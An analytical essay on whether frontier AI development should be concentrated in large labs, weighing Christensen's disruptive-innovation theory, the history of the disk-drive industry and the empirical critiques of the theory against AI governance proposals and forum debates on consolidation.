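# Small Teams, Disruptive Innovation and the Case for Keeping Frontier AI in Large Labs

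## The question and the terms it depends on

Disruptive innovation is Clayton Christensen's term for a product that starts out worse on the measures an industry's main customers value, sells to customers the leading firms overlook, and improves until it takes the main market. Christensen, who taught at Harvard Business School, developed the idea in the 1990s from the history of disk drives, in which new firms introduced the drives that overturned the industry. He found that established firms were good at sustaining innovations, which improve a product on the measures its main customers already value.

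A handful of large companies train the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and proposals for government oversight mostly begin with those companies. A typical example is *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, which the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) addressed to the White House's science policy office. It recommends that the law require frontier developers to assess their models' risks by testing for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine the models, follow shared rules on release and meet cybersecurity standards. Licences might come later. The response also identifies computing power as a particularly promising point of control.

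A regulator who follows this advice has to know who the developers are, which is not hard while they are a few companies with enormous data centres. But if the innovations that overturn industries come from small outsiders, a regulator watching a few large AI labs could inspect every improvement to existing systems and still miss a more important innovation made elsewhere.

### Firms, models and compute

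An incumbent is a firm already established in the earlier technology, as Nokia was in mobile phones when the iPhone appeared in 2007. An entrant is a firm whose first product in an industry uses the new technology. Apple was the entrant in that case, and it was already a large computer company, so an entrant need not be small, though people often assume it is. A spin-out is a new firm founded by people who left an incumbent. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees started in 2021, is a spin-out of OpenAI. Spin-outs are hard to classify as insiders or outsiders because their founders bring much of what they learned at the incumbent.

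A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. GPT-4 was one when OpenAI released it in March 2023 but no longer is. A dangerous capability is one that could contribute to mass harm, such as giving substantial help with biological weapons, carrying out large cyberattacks, or acting beyond human control. For example, a model would have a dangerous capability if it could guide someone with no laboratory training through making a lethal virus. The frontier advances every few months, but the level of capability needed to help make a virus stays roughly the same, so a developer far behind the leaders can still reach it, later and perhaps more cheaply.

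An independent group is an organisation that can reach a given capability without another developer's permission. A company that trains its own models is independent, but a startup whose product uses OpenAI's models over the internet is not, because OpenAI can cut off its access. Someone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify) is independent only for the capabilities that model has.

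Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI model. Researchers usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Training a language model takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token. A parameter is a number that training adjusts, and a token is a word or piece of a word in the training text. OpenAI's 2020 model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, so training it took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

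### Three senses of "small"

Most of the confusion comes from the word "small", which can describe a firm, a research team or a budget. A small firm has few employees and little revenue. A small research team is a few people working on one project, though their employer may be very large. A small budget means little money, which in AI largely means little compute.

The history of GPT-3 shows that team size, company size and the cost of an experiment don't always go together. Eight researchers at Google, one of the largest companies in the world, designed the transformer, the type of neural network used in GPT-3 and later language models, and published it in 2017. The biggest model in their paper took about 2 × 10^19 FLOP to train, on one machine with eight graphics chips, so the experiment was cheap, leaving aside salaries and whatever Google had spent on ideas that failed. OpenAI, which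 then adopted the design, had little more than a hundred employees at the start of 2020. But Microsoft had invested $1 billion in it the year before, and it trained GPT-3 with more than ten thousand times the compute of the Google experiment.

People who say that "small groups" will drive AI can thus mean that new firms win markets, that small teams have more original ideas, or that groups with little money can build the most capable systems. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. Universities are a useful test case because most are large institutions full of small teams, and they have hardly any compute by the standards of AI companies. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, wants more of the leading research to happen in the open, and credits universities and open collaboration with much of the innovation behind today's AI.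 But Konwinski also writes that the frontier has outgrown any single university, and asks for a shared research body with frontier-scale compute, funded by public, philanthropic and company money. On this account, small teams can produce original ideas even if groups with little money can't build frontier systems.

### The argument in six premises

Set out in full, the worry about small outsiders runs as follows.

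1. Disruptive innovations tend to come from small outsiders.
2. Incumbents miss them because their resource allocation, the process by which a firm decides which projects get money, staff and computing power, blocks such projects.
3. The step from present AI to dangerous AI would be an innovation of this kind.
4. So many independent groups could take that step.
5. The more groups that could take it, the greater the risk.
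6. Large labs are easier to oversee than small groups.

Premises 1 and 2 concern industries in general, and business historians can test them without knowing anything about AI. Premise 2 supplies a mechanism for the record of small outsiders, which could otherwise be due to luck or to the number of small firms. This mechanism gives a reason to expect the pattern to recur wherever large firms choose projects in the same way.

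The third premise extends the argument from business to AI, which requires an extra assumption. Christensen defined disruption by products and customers, while a dangerous capability is defined by the harm it can do. For the step to dangerous AI to be disruptive in Christensen's sense, it would have to look unattractive to the large labs at first. For example, a new training method might do worse than the standard one on the usual tests and in the products that bring in revenue, so that no large lab gives it much compute, but improve quickly when developed by someone with no existing business to protect. If the step comes instead from larger training runs and steady refinement of present methods, it is a sustaining innovation, and under Christensen's own theory we would expect the incumbents to get there first.

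Premise 4 does not follow from the first three premises alone. One outsider can overturn an industry in which a hundred others failed, so "a small outsider will probably do it" implies "many groups could do it" only if the step needs neither rare talent nor a great amount of compute. (In the extreme case, very many people could build dangerous AI.) The argument also requires "small" to keep the same meaning throughout, but the word describes firms in premise 1, while premise 4 depends mostly on budgets.

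Simple arithmetic illustrates the reasoning behind premise 5. Suppose each group able to take the step has a 5 per cent chance of taking it recklessly, whatever the others do. With three groups, the chance that at least one is reckless is 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14 per cent. With fifty, it is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 per cent. The 5 per cent is invented, and real groups watch and copy one another, but under these assumptions the risk rises with the number of groups. The group that acts would also not be typical. Hornbein summarises this problem, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse, as the people who most underestimate the harm of an action being the most likely to take it without anyone else's consent.

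Premise 6 rests on the fact that a company with thousands of staff and its own data centres has an address, a legal department and a reputation to protect. An inspector would find much less to examine in a team of five people who rent computers by the hour.

### Two policies from one argument

Together, the six premises support two different policies. If more groups mean more risk and large labs are easier to oversee, governments should concentrate capability in large labs and keep it there. If the dangerous step is likely to come from a small outsider, governments should extend oversight to small groups. Concentration here refers to who can build the most capable models. Those models can still be widely used, as when a few companies train models that anyone with a browser can consult.

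A government could try to do both, but the argument's own premises make each policy difficult. Concentration works only if few capable groups remain outside the large labs, and according to premise 4 there are many. Extending oversight to small groups works only if inspectors can find them, and premise 6 implies that those groups will be hard to find.

An early, informal statement of the concentration view comes from a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Raemon (2023), in *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard*, had examined a plan in which a lab uses weak AI to help make stronger AI safe, makes its systems more powerful in stages, and stops when the next stage looks too dangerous. Raemon doubted that most organisations could do this, because staff who do not believe in the danger will work around the safety rules, projects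 are hard to halt once under way, and researchers who dislike a pause can resign and continue elsewhere.

One reader replied that it would be good to gather AI researchers into bigger organisations, which would work "more slowly and carefully" under closer monitoring, compulsory oversight and more bureaucracy. But the reader saw no way to bring this about, and did not expect every independent researcher or small group to adopt safe practices voluntarily. The reader judged a big lab 4 to 5 times more likely than a small group or individual to make the final breakthrough to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can. If those are the only possibilities, a small group or individual has a 17 to 20 per cent chance of getting there first, which the reader called "not great odds". The reader feared that a proud inventor would announce the result before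 anyone could decide to keep it quiet, and that reckless people around the world would then build on it.

The ratio is a guess, and the comment doesn't explain how it was reached. The comment is useful because it relies so little on Christensen. Its writer thinks the breakthrough is more likely to come from a large lab, the reverse of what premises 1 to 3 suggest, but still wants consolidation because a one in five or six chance that it comes from elsewhere is too high given the stakes. The case for concentration can therefore hold even if the disk drive analogy fails, whereas the case for turning attention towards small groups depends much more on that analogy.

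The comment also reverses premise 2. A slow process that underfunds odd projects is a defect in a company that wants to stay in business, but it is the main attraction of a large organisation for someone who fears what those projects might produce. Writers on AI policy disagree about whether such slowness is an advantage. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* lists extra bureaucracy and reduced innovation among the reasons why merging the Western projects might slow the United States down, and so fail to lengthen its lead over China. A reader objected to that framing. Davidson, who co-wrote the piece, understood the reader to mean that a slowdown would give people more time to make AI safe, and so would count in favour of a merger. Davidson called this position reasonable but did not adopt it. Bureaucracy that slows everything also makes an organisation less competent,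 and Davidson wanted competent people who could prioritise reducing risk.

Contrary to the reader, Raemon thought a new AI organisation should stay small until it has a sound safety culture and a plan for preserving that culture as it grows. Another commenter thought culture was the wrong place to begin. This commenter argued that fines and public embarrassment push companies into careful habits, and that a company with highly developed risk management nearly always answers to a government regulator. On this view, a lab's size matters less than whether some authority can punish it.

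Some proposals go further than consolidation among companies. In *Should we nationalize AI development?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant imagined a government project that hired the AI companies' former employees and invited talented people from every nation to join. The participant expected that many of its staff would be worried about catastrophe, and that a government would care more than a company about harm to outsiders.

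Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably be ineffective or counterproductive, and would concentrate power unsustainably. That objection applies to both policies, since a government would need extensive surveillance to oversee every small group. Konwinski also regards concentrated power over AI as a danger in its own right. Howard and Konwinski both dispute premise 5. If the danger is a few organisations with unchecked power, additional independent groups may lower the risk.

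## How small firms overtook large ones in the disk drive industry

The idea that incumbents miss disruptive innovations because of how they choose projects comes mainly from the history of one industry, hard disk drives. In *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry*, Christensen (1993) followed the makers of these drives from IBM's first model in the 1950s to the early 1990s, and asked why most of the large companies that created the industry had been unable to stay in it. In *The Innovator's Dilemma*, the book that made the theory famous, Christensen (1997) recalled a friend telling him that geneticists study fruit flies because a generation lasts a day, and that disk drive companies were the closest thing to fruit flies in business.

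A hard disk drive stores data as magnetised spots on a spinning disk. A tiny electromagnet called the head moves across the disk to write and read the spots. IBM's first drive was the size of a large refrigerator and held 5 megabytes (MB) on fifty disks. The smallest 20 MB drive shrank from 800 cubic inches in 1978 to 1.4 in 1993. Seventeen firms made drives in 1976, all fairly large and diversified. By 1995, all except IBM's drive operation had failed or sold out to another company.

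Christensen relied on *Disk/Trend Report*, an annual market research publication with figures from 1976 onwards, and on interviews with more than sixty executives. He used the records to identify which company had sold each new technology first and how long the others took to follow. He classed firms as established or entrant separately for each technology, so a company's classification could change. Seagate was an entrant with the 5.25-inch drive in 1980 and an established firm when the 3.5-inch drive appeared four years later.

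The leading disk drive firms were ahead on the hardest and fastest-moving technologies. If Clayton Christensen's initial guess had been right, they should have fallen behind on these. In this technology mudslide hypothesis, as he called it, managing a drive company was like climbing a hill while mud poured down it, and any firm that paused would be buried.

### What the established firms did well

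A disk drive head in the 1970s was a coil of copper wire around a core of iron oxide, or ferrite. Engineers ground the core ever finer so that it could write smaller spots, but head makers saw as early as 1965 that this would reach a limit. Thin-film heads, which manufacturers etch by the photographic methods used for computer chips, replaced ferrite ones. By Christensen's account, IBM spent 14 years and $300 million developing them. Of the more than sixty firms that entered the industry between 1981 and 1986, only five tried thin-film heads in their first products, and all five were commercial failures. (Christensen's later count, for 1982 to 1986, is four.) Even Maxtor and Conner Peripherals, entrants that competed hard on performance, started with ferrite heads and turned to thin film later.

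The disks went through a similar change. Manufacturers had coated them with particles of iron oxide, and now replaced the particles with a thin film of metal. IBM, Control Data, Digital Equipment, Storage Technology and Ampex each spent more than eight years and more than $50 million on this work. Few entrants attempted it in their first products, and most of those that did soon closed.

Both changes were sustaining innovations, since they gave existing customers more data per square inch. A sustaining innovation can be large and difficult. Thin-film heads made much of the industry's experience with ferrite obsolete, but they were still sustaining because mainframe manufacturers wanted the new drives for the same reasons as the old ones.

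Cost alone doesn't explain why established firms led. A start-up could not spend $300 million on a component, which would explain why IBM got there first, but established firms also led when the advance was cheap, as with run-length-limited (RLL) codes. These codes changed the markers that a drive records on the disk to show where a new piece of data begins. The new markers took up less room, which let manufacturers go from double-density to triple-density disks. The improvement was relatively simple and cost far less than a new head, yet established firms pioneered it and the entrants followed.

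### The smaller drives

Architectural innovation means fitting largely unchanged components together in a new way. Christensen took the term from Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark, who introduced it in 1990. In a typical 8-inch disk drive, for example, a 110-volt motor in one corner turned the disks with pulleys and a belt. Designers of the 5.25-inch drive put a flat 12-volt motor under the spindle instead. Both drives still recorded magnetically on disks turned by an electric motor.

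A new architecture can be a sustaining innovation. In 1973 IBM introduced the Winchester design, which sealed the disks inside the drive instead of using removable packs. It gave mainframe makers denser storage, and the firms that had led in removable packs also led in 14-inch Winchester drives. The later move to smaller disks was different, as Christensen's comparison of typical drives on sale in 1981 shows.

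| | 8-inch drive, for minicomputers | 5.25-inch drive, for desktop computers |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 60 MB | 10 MB |
| Time to reach data | 30 milliseconds | 160 milliseconds |
| Cost per megabyte | $50 | $200 |
| Price of the drive | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Volume | 566 cubic inches | 150 cubic inches |
| Weight | 21 pounds | 6 pounds |

Minicomputers were about the size of a desk, so their manufacturers had no reason to want the smaller 5.25-inch drive, which held a sixth as much as the larger drive and cost four times as much per megabyte. Personal computer makers needed a smaller drive, because the larger one weighed 21 pounds and was no use to them at any price per megabyte. The 5.25-inch drive was thus a disruptive innovation in Christensen's sense.

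Developing an 8-inch, 5.25-inch or 3.5-inch architecture was also cheap. According to Christensen, it typically cost less than $2 million, under 1 per cent of what IBM had spent on thin-film heads. The firms assembled these drives largely from standard parts. Yet the established companies, which had led the industry through its most expensive technologies, were late to all three. Two years after the first 8-inch drive appeared, entrants made up four of the six firms producing them. At the same point for the 5.25-inch drive, they made up 80 per cent of producers. Two-thirds of the 14-inch makers never introduced an 8-inch model, and the rest did so about two years after the entrants. Half of the 8-inch makers had no 5.25-inch product by 1985 and never introduced one. By 1988 only 35 per cent of the established 5.25-inch firms had a 3.5-inch drive.

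The established firms that were late to adopt the new designs were able to build them but had decided not to. Henderson and Clark had argued that a company that organises its engineers around the parts of its present product may struggle to rearrange those parts. Christensen tested whether this explained the delay by comparing how much performance different firms got from a given level of component technology. Individual firms differed consistently, but he found no statistically significant difference between established firms and entrants. The 8-inch models that established firms introduced in 1981 also performed almost exactly as well, on average, as those the entrants introduced that year.

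Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018), in *Disruptive Innovation*, recount how a theory of technological change became a broader one of innovation and competition. They also describe how earlier work, including Christensen and Michael Raynor's in 2003, refined these definitions by dividing disruption according to where it begins. A low-end disruption starts with the least demanding customers in an existing market, as small steel mills did. A new-market disruption starts with people who had previously bought nothing of the kind. The small disk drives fit the second description better, at least at first, because earlier drives had been too big and expensive for the machines that used the small ones. Christensen and his colleagues also complain that many writers now call any new threat disruptive. A search for the theory's vocabulary between 1993 and 2016 found 133 academic articles in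 management and 66,773 articles in general-interest publications.

### How customers came to control the budget

Christensen drew on the work of Joseph Bower, a colleague at Harvard Business School, to explain why capable firms turned down cheap and feasible products. Bower's *Managing the Resource Allocation Process* (1970) examined how large companies decide on investments. Senior executives give final approval, but they choose among proposals that managers below them already support. Bower found that projects justified by lower cost or better quality tended to stall, while projects moved forward when managers believed the company lacked the capacity to meet its sales. A customer waiting with an order protects everyone who backs a project, because if it fails they can show that someone asked for it.

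Christensen and Bower (1996), in *Customer Power, Strategic Investment, and the Failure of Leading Firms*, combined this with the disk drive evidence. In their model, the demands of powerful customers determine which programmes gain momentum inside the firm, and a project with no customers yet gets neither momentum nor resources. They had made the point to managers a year earlier in *Disruptive Technologies* (Bower and Christensen, 1995), which listed established companies that had missed this kind of change. For example, Xerox let Canon create the market for small copiers, and IBM was years late to minicomputers, although these were much simpler machines than mainframes.

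Seagate's handling of the 3.5-inch drive is an example of this process. Rodime, a Scottish start-up, developed the first such drive in 1984, and by early 1985 Seagate's engineers had working prototypes. Following normal practice, the company's marketing staff showed them to customers, who were manufacturers such as IBM and resellers of full-sized desktop computers. These customers showed little interest. They wanted 40 or 60 MB for their next models, while the prototype offered 20 MB at a higher cost per megabyte. The new drive was also lighter and used less power, but neither was an advantage in a desktop computer.

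Seagate's programme manager lowered the sales forecast accordingly. The executives then calculated that the same engineers could bring in more revenue by working on new 5.25-inch products, and cancelled the 3.5-inch drive. It is hard to say who made the mistake. Marketing asked its existing customers, who answered truthfully about their own needs, and the executives chose the option with the higher expected revenue. Nobody had asked manufacturers of portable computers, because Seagate did not sell to any and very few existed in 1985.

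Seagate was generally willing to adopt new technology. In 1984 it began using voice coil motors, which position the head more accurately than the stepper motors in its earlier drives. This was a major shift in its design philosophy, and customers who wanted more capacity could see how the new motors would help.

In the next step of Christensen's sequence, people leave established firms to start new ones. Conner Peripherals, named after Seagate co-founder Finis Conner, was a spin-out of Seagate and Miniscribe, another maker of 5.25-inch drives. Compaq, a computer manufacturer that wanted small, rugged drives, put $16 million into the new company according to Christensen's 1993 account, or $30 million according to his 1997 book. Conner began shipping 3.5-inch drives in 1987 and took in $113 million in its first year, nearly all from Compaq. Most of the drives went into portable computers and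 small-footprint desktops, whose makers accepted less capacity in exchange for lower weight and power consumption.

Seagate first shipped a 3.5-inch drive in early 1988, three years after its prototypes. By then the industry had sold nearly $750 million worth of them. Industry observers told Christensen that as of 1991 almost none of Seagate's 3.5-inch drives had gone to makers of portable computers, the new market. Seagate was selling them to its existing customers in place of 5.25-inch drives, and many came with frames so that they would fit computers designed for the larger size.

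Incumbents' slowness is commonly explained by their fear of competing with themselves, which Christensen called a self-fulfilling prophecy in Seagate's case. In 1985 a 3.5-inch drive sold to laptop makers would have taken few sales from Seagate's desktop business. Seagate waited until the new drives were good enough for desktops, and by 1988 they took many. Its revenues stagnated, and in 1989 it bought Control Data's disk drive operations, a purchase that Christensen and most industry observers credited with saving the company. By 1993 Seagate was a weak third in its original market, behind Conner and Quantum, which had pioneered the 3.5-inch drive there.

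Buyers' priorities help explain why established firms so regularly rejected smaller drives. Christensen used the prices of thousands of drive models to estimate how much each feature added to the price. In 1988, mainframe makers paid an average of $1.65 for one more megabyte, and makers of portables paid $1.17. Desktop and portable makers would pay a high price to save a cubic inch of space, while mainframe and minicomputer makers would pay nothing.

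Profit margins also discouraged makers of 14-inch drives from entering the minicomputer market. These firms typically earned gross margins of about 60 per cent, meaning that 60 cents of each dollar of sales remained after the direct cost of making the product. They needed that margin to pay for research, custom designs and a sales force. Margins were around 40 per cent on the 8-inch drives used in minicomputers and 25 per cent on drives for desktops. To enter the minicomputer market, a 14-inch firm would have had to move engineers to a product with a lower margin and a smaller market, which none of its customers had requested. A 40 per cent margin was acceptable to a start-up with no other business.

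### How the smaller drives caught up

This explains why entrants had the new markets to themselves, but not why they went on to take the old ones. To explain that, Christensen compared how fast the capacity buyers bought with a typical computer grew with how fast the capacity manufacturers could build into a drive of a given size grew.

Suppose a small drive starts with capacity S, which grows at a yearly rate g, and the typical machine in the established market comes with capacity D, which grows at a slower rate d. The two are equal after

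t = ln(D/S) / ln((1 + g)/(1 + d)) years.

In Christensen's figures, the capacity of 8-inch drives starts at 20 MB in 1978 and grows 50 per cent a year, while mainframe demand starts at 160 MB in 1976 and grows 17 per cent a year. By 1978 mainframe demand is 160 × 1.17^2, or about 219 MB, which is about eleven times the drives' capacity. That ratio shrinks by a factor of 1.5/1.17, or 1.28, each year. At that rate the drives catch up with demand after 9.6 years, in 1987–88, when both are at about 1,000 MB.

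Christensen's own data show 8-inch capacity catching up with mainframe demand in 1986, earlier than in this calculation. Real capacities did not grow at exactly constant rates, and the result is sensitive to the inputs. A starting capacity of 30 MB instead of 20, or growth of 58 per cent instead of 50, would move the date to 1986. The rates in *The Innovator's Dilemma* give a later date. There, mainframe demand starts at 130 MB in 1974 and grows 15 per cent a year, while 8-inch capacity grows by "more than 40 percent". With growth of exactly 40 per cent from 20 MB in 1978, 8-inch capacity catches up only around 1990. Under all these assumptions, supply grows faster than demand, and if that continues for long enough, a small drive that started far behind will catch up.

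Cheaper mainframes needed less disk capacity than typical ones, so makers of 8-inch drives could supply the lower end of the market by the mid-1980s. By then they were producing in large volumes, which had brought their cost per megabyte below that of 14-inch drives. The smaller disks also had a mechanical advantage, because a given percentage of vibration moved the head a shorter distance from its target. Over three or four years, 8-inch drives displaced 14-inch drives from lower-end mainframes, and eventually every independent maker of 14-inch drives left the industry.

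In 1978, a 14-inch drive manufacturer had most of a decade's warning before the 8-inch firms overtook it. The warning was easy to ignore because the manufacturer's own drives were improving by 22 per cent a year, faster than its mainframe customers' needs were growing, and those customers kept asking for more. It was also moving towards supercomputers, where margins were better, and the 8-inch firms were still far below it in the market.

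The entrants also relied heavily on other companies' research to improve their drives quickly. Capacity grew at similar rates in 8-inch, 5.25-inch and 3.5-inch drives, which Christensen attributed to the assemblers of each size having reasonable access to the same advances in components. Companies such as Quantum and Maxtor bought their heads and disks from specialist suppliers. A firm could spend $2 million on a new architecture and then improve it every year because others had spent hundreds of millions on heads. If the owners of the component technology had kept it to themselves, the smaller drives might have reached the capacity mainstream customers needed much later, or never.

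### Who the entrants were

Most of the new firms were start-ups founded by people from established drive makers. Rodime's engineers had worked at Burroughs, an American computer company, and Conner's had worked at Seagate and Miniscribe. Christensen identified four start-ups whose founders had no direct experience of the industry. The other founders were outsiders only in that they had no existing customers to satisfy, since they had learned to build disk drives at a large company.

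Some entrants were not small either. The independent Japanese manufacturers had all come from related businesses, and none was a start-up. Shugart Associates, one of the four firms that pioneered the 8-inch hard drive, was an independent maker of floppy disk drives until Xerox bought it for $40 million in 1977 and took it into hard drives. The venture brought in about $400 million in total but never made a profit, and Xerox closed it in 1985.

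Christensen counted 138 entrants, of which 103 failed and six were absorbed into other companies. The pioneers of one generation of drives also did badly in the next, for the same reasons as their predecessors. Of the four leading 8-inch firms, only Micropolis became a significant manufacturer of 5.25-inch drives. Quantum missed that size almost completely, and its revenues collapsed. It survived by merging with Plus Development, a subsidiary it partly owned, whose 3.5-inch design and executives became the basis of what was essentially a new company.

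IBM managed the transitions differently, with separate organisations in San Jose, Rochester (Minnesota) and Fujisawa making drives for mainframes, mid-range machines and personal computers respectively. It also had its own computer divisions as guaranteed customers, so Christensen left manufacturers of this type out of his comparison of which firms adopted each drive size and when. His finding that incumbents failed therefore applies to firms that had to sell their drives to other companies.

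A manager in 1982 could not tell from a drawing which new drive architecture would matter. That year Syquest introduced a 3.9-inch drive with a removable cartridge, which sold well for back-up storage but remained limited to that use. Alpha Data spent more than a decade trying to sell a 14-inch drive with a separate head for every track. An established firm lost little by turning down such designs, and funding every odd proposal from its engineers would have been expensive. The Seagate decision looks foolish mainly because we now know that the small drive it rejected would succeed.

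The established firms led two of the five main changes of architecture, the 14-inch Winchester drive and the 2.5-inch drive, although earlier moves to smaller drives had ruined their predecessors. Prairietek, an entrant, announced the first 2.5-inch drive in 1989 and took nearly all of a $30 million market. Conner announced its own in early 1990 and had 95 per cent of sales by the end of the year. Prairietek declared bankruptcy in late 1991. Conner succeeded because it already sold 3.5-inch drives to laptop manufacturers, who were now building notebooks and wanted smaller drives. But when the 1.8-inch drive followed in 1992, its largest early market was portable heart monitors. No established drive maker supplied that market, and by 1995 entrants had 98 per cent of 1.8-inch sales.

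## Tests of Christensen's theory and rival explanations for slow incumbents

The 1.8-inch drive gave Christensen and Bower a chance to forecast a disruption in advance. They wrote that established firms were ignoring the new size just as they had ignored earlier ones, and suggested that companies sticking with 2.5-inch drives would lose their place to new competitors. Gary Marks, a marketing executive at Conner Peripherals, publicly disagreed, and they replied that he was making "exactly the mistake we warn against". But Marks was right. By 2015, 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch drives dominated the industry and nobody made 1.8-inch drives any more.

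### Checking Christensen's own cases

Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh recount this episode in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (*MIT Sloan Management Review*, 2015), but most of the article is about a larger test. They took 77 cases that Christensen and Michael Raynor had presented as disruptions in *The Innovator's Dilemma* and its sequel, *The Innovator's Solution*, and asked 79 experts about them. Many of the experts were historians and business professors who had studied the industry concerned. The interviewers did not mention disruption until the end, to avoid prompting the experts. King and Baatartogtokh wanted to know whether each case had four elements that Christensen and Raynor describe.

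| Element | Cases that had it, out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 53 |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed (overshoot) | 17 |
| Incumbents could have responded to the newcomer but failed to | 47 |
| Incumbents floundered as a result | 48 |
| All four | 7 |

Amazon and Salesforce were among the few cases that fitted the theory well, but the experts described others quite differently. The local butchers whom the big Chicago meatpackers replaced in the 1880s had used the same tools for decades, so they were not on a path of improvement. American airlines could not legally compete on price until 1978. Post offices lacked both the skills and the freedom to build an email service that would beat AOL. When asked whether surgery had overshot its customers' needs before less invasive methods arrived, one doctor asked whether that would mean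 "too little risk of death".

An obvious weakness of the survey is that it used 79 experts for 77 cases, or about one each. Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere made this point in *Debating Disruptive Innovation*, a set of replies by Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman in the same journal, and added that the theory has more than four elements. King and Baatartogtokh accept that an expert may have misjudged a particular case, but think it would take more than a few random errors to change the result. The sample also favoured the theory, since the theory's proponents had picked the cases.

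Joshua Gans of the University of Toronto thought the test too literal. In Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015), Gans proposed discarding the 24 cases in which incumbents were not improving, because the theory is about well-run firms, and ignoring overshoot as a side issue. Gans also wanted a stricter test of failure that counted only setbacks from which a firm does not recover. The claim that survives in this reading is that a firm can be slow to respond to an entrant because it is doing well with its present customers.

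Dropping overshoot makes a large difference to the count, because only 17 of the 77 cases had it and so at most 17 could have had all four elements. If the other three elements occurred independently of one another, about 20 cases would have all three, still a minority. Baatartogtokh replied to Gans that overshoot cannot be a side issue, because it is what leaves room for a newcomer at the bottom of the market.

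The disk drive figures suggest that each of them is partly right. An incumbent can lose its market without giving its own customers more than they want. But the entrant's product catches up only if it improves faster than those customers' demands grow, and often it doesn't. Buyers of office computer networks, for instance, kept finding uses for the extra speed. Christensen and Raynor predicted in 2003 that ultrasound would displace X-ray imaging, but X-ray tomography and then magnetic resonance imaging improved so much that ultrasound remained limited to specialised uses such as prenatal care.

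King and Baatartogtokh offer other reasons why newcomers won. They think that in at least 40 per cent of the cases, changing conditions favoured whichever firms could operate on the largest scale, old or new, and that in at least 30 per cent, a new opportunity attracted so many entrants that one of them was likely to win. Suppose 100 firms, ten of them incumbents, are looking for the best way to sell something online, and each is equally likely to find it first. The winner will be a newcomer 90 per cent of the time, even though newcomers are no better at looking. The same explanation may apply to disk drives, since most of Christensen's entrants failed. A long list of small firms that won is therefore weak evidence about the odds facing any one of them. However, the number of entrants would not explain why Seagate cancelled a drive that its engineers had already built.

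All these cases were first chosen as examples of disruption. Sood and Tellis (2011), in *Demystifying Disruption*, avoided that problem by following whole markets. They tested hypotheses on 36 technologies from seven markets, looking at those that at first performed worse than the established technology. Incumbents introduced such technologies as often as entrants did. The new technologies were no cheaper than the old ones and rarely disrupted firms. In a later summary, Sood and Tellis (2014) described a company's chances of being disrupted as rather low, but still advised companies to watch for new technologies. Their definition of disruption depends on performance alone, whereas Christensen's also requires that the first buyers be people the incumbents overlook, so he would not have counted some of the 36 technologies as disruptive.

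### Lepore's objections and the replies

Jill Lepore, a historian at Harvard, brought the dispute to a wider public in *The New Yorker* in June 2014. She pointed out that Seagate, the theory's best-known example of a disrupted incumbent, was still a leader in disk drives, while many of the companies that had challenged the incumbents were gone. US Steel was still the largest American steel producer, and Lepore thought labour problems had hurt it more than the small mills had. She also considered the theory circular, because one can always say that a failed firm failed because it did not disrupt. Slate (2014) found her rereading of the cases compelling, but thought that hand-picked counterexamples could not refute the theory any more than hand-picked examples could prove it.

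Raynor answered in Deloitte's *Of waves and ripples*. On steel, he compared US Steel with Nucor, which had started with small mills making reinforcing bar. US Steel's revenue grew from $4.4 billion in 1966 to $19.3 billion in 2012, while Nucor's grew from $21 million to $19.4 billion. The disk drive industry had become more stable since the 1980s, but Raynor argued that the theory doesn't require disruption to continue forever. He also denied that incumbents have to collapse. In his account, the theory is only that disruption gives entrants better odds of success than attacking incumbents directly. US Steel is then no longer a counterexample, but this claim is much weaker than the one in the subtitle of the first edition of *The Innovator's Dilemma*, "When new technologies cause great firms to fail".

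Lepore's objection to Christensen's definition of success deserves more weight than Raynor gave it. Christensen counted a disk drive firm as successful if its revenue reached $50 million, in 1987 dollars, in any year between 1977 and 1989, whatever happened to it later. Raynor replied that every definition of success is arbitrary and that Lepore had not shown that a different one would change the findings. But Shugart's hard drive venture must have passed this test despite being unprofitable, since it took in about $400 million over at most eight years.

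Christensen responded to Lepore in an interview but did not address the disk drive example, according to Electronic Design's *Lepore challenges 'The Innovator's Dilemma,' Christensen responds*. Four years later, he and colleagues gave a fuller answer, acknowledging that the original theory was a correlation to which researchers later added causes. They also considered whether anyone could use the theory to make predictions. In 2004, Christensen and two co-authors had published forecasts for six industries, and four of the six turned out as expected.

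Raynor had also run experiments with 48 ventures that Intel had started, about 10 per cent of which survived. Business students read disguised plans for six of them and tried to pick the survivors, but did no better than that base rate. After some teaching on disruption, they did significantly better on six more. Raynor puts the gain in accuracy at up to 50 per cent, which on a base of 10 per cent would mean about 15 per cent accuracy. Christensen and colleagues admit that the sample was small and that a venture's survival is not the same as winning a market.

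### Experienced firms entered more often

King had tested the theory on hard drives, the industry Christensen studied, long before the survey. In *Incumbent Entry into New Market Niches* (2002), King and Christopher Tucci studied 174 organisations that made hard drives between 1976 and 1995, and estimated the chance each year that an existing manufacturer would start making the next size down. If serving existing customers blinds managers to new markets, the firms that had sold the most drives in the older sizes should have been the slowest to make the smaller ones.

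King and Tucci estimated that a disk-drive maker one standard deviation above that year's average in sales experience had about 1.9 times the odds of entering the new market the following year as a firm with average experience. Firms with the densest drives, which presumably had the most demanding customers, were no less likely than others to enter. Japanese ownership had the largest effect, multiplying the odds by about eight. An earlier move from one drive size to another did not raise the odds. Companies generally sold more drives if they entered than if they stayed out, and King and Tucci inferred that managers chose to enter when their firm's experience would be valuable in the new market.

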